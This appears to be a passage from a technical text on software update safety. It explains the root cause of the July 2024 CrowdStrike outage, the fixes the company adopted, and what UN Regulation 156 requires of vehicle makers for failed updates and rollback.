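CrowdStrike sells security software for business computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a small data file that caused more than 8 million Windows systems to restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file contained patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike distinguishes such files from its AI models. The case is still relevant to model updates because an already installed program failed when it read new data.

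CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. In February 2024, the company had added a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 fields, but the code that passed values to the pattern-matching program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.

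One of the patterns in the July file required a specific value in field 21. The program tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's software loads early when a computer starts, which helps explain why restarting so often led straight to another crash. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company's own analysis and an outside review both found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

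CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but the 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in field 21. Before release, a separate program, the validator, checked the July file against the definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the validator approved a file that the installed software could not handle. A manifest can fail in the same way if someone writes the robot's compatibility rules from the design documents and nobody checks them against the robot.

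Several simple checks would have prevented the outage. Comparing the two counts when building the software would have revealed the error in February. A bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash. Loading the actual July file on a few test computers, the equivalent of a known-answer test on the robot's own chip, would also have prevented it. A staged release could have limited the crashes to a small group, though it would not have prevented the first ones.

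CrowdStrike adopted all of these measures. It added the bounds check on 25 July and began comparing the counts on 27 July. It now tests every new pattern, not only the first of each type, and each field needs a test without a wildcard. It releases new patterns to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, waiting after each step to collect data. Customers have more control over when and where they receive these files. By the evening of 29 July, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running the software were online again, a level within the normal weekly variation.

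None of the report's six findings calls for a computer to return to its previous file automatically after repeated crashes. The staged process includes withdrawing a bad file, but that helps little if the computer crashes before it can receive the instruction. A retry counter like U-Boot's could have ended many of the restart loops if the program reading the counter ran before CrowdStrike's.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

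Vehicle makers in many countries have a legal duty to plan for failed updates. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. A robot that drives on pavements probably falls outside it. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so a file of weights should count.

Paragraph 7.2.1.1 requires makers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent their compromise and reasonably prevent invalid updates". It doesn't prescribe signatures or any other method. The regulation mentions checksums and hashes only as examples of data for detecting changes. Makers must also show how they protect an update before installation begins and how they protect the system that delivers it.

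Paragraph 7.2.2.1.1 requires the manufacturer to ensure that, if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Two slots satisfy the first option, but a vehicle with only one slot can still comply by entering a safe state and waiting for a technician.

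The next paragraph allows an update only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, including power for a possible return to the previous version. If updating while driving may be unsafe, the maker must show how it will keep the vehicle from being driven during the update. Afterwards, it must be possible to tell the user whether the update succeeded. Google's update program for Android typically doesn't notify users whether the phone started the new version or returned to the old one, according to the Android Open Source Project.

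Before sending an update, the maker must compare it with the last known hardware and software of each target vehicle. This duty is the most relevant to a mismatch like CrowdStrike's, although comparing only the documentation would have repeated the validator's mistake. The maker must also record that the update passed its tests, but UNECE lets the maker choose the tests, subject to the approval authority's assessment. It does not require shadow running, a staged release or a set number of test inputs.

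In November 2025, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a set of amendments with 42 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). The amendments concern the identification numbers of approved software, according to the summary of the proposal from GlobalAutoRegs (2025). In May 2026, working groups were still discussing further changes, including how these numbers should apply to separate components (GlobalAutoRegs).

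The regulation doesn't define a failed update, though it clearly covers an installation that stops halfway. Tesla's 2021 release installed normally, and the false braking began only after a car came out of sleep mode. A maker could argue that such an update had not failed in the regulation's sense, so the duty to restore the previous version did not apply.
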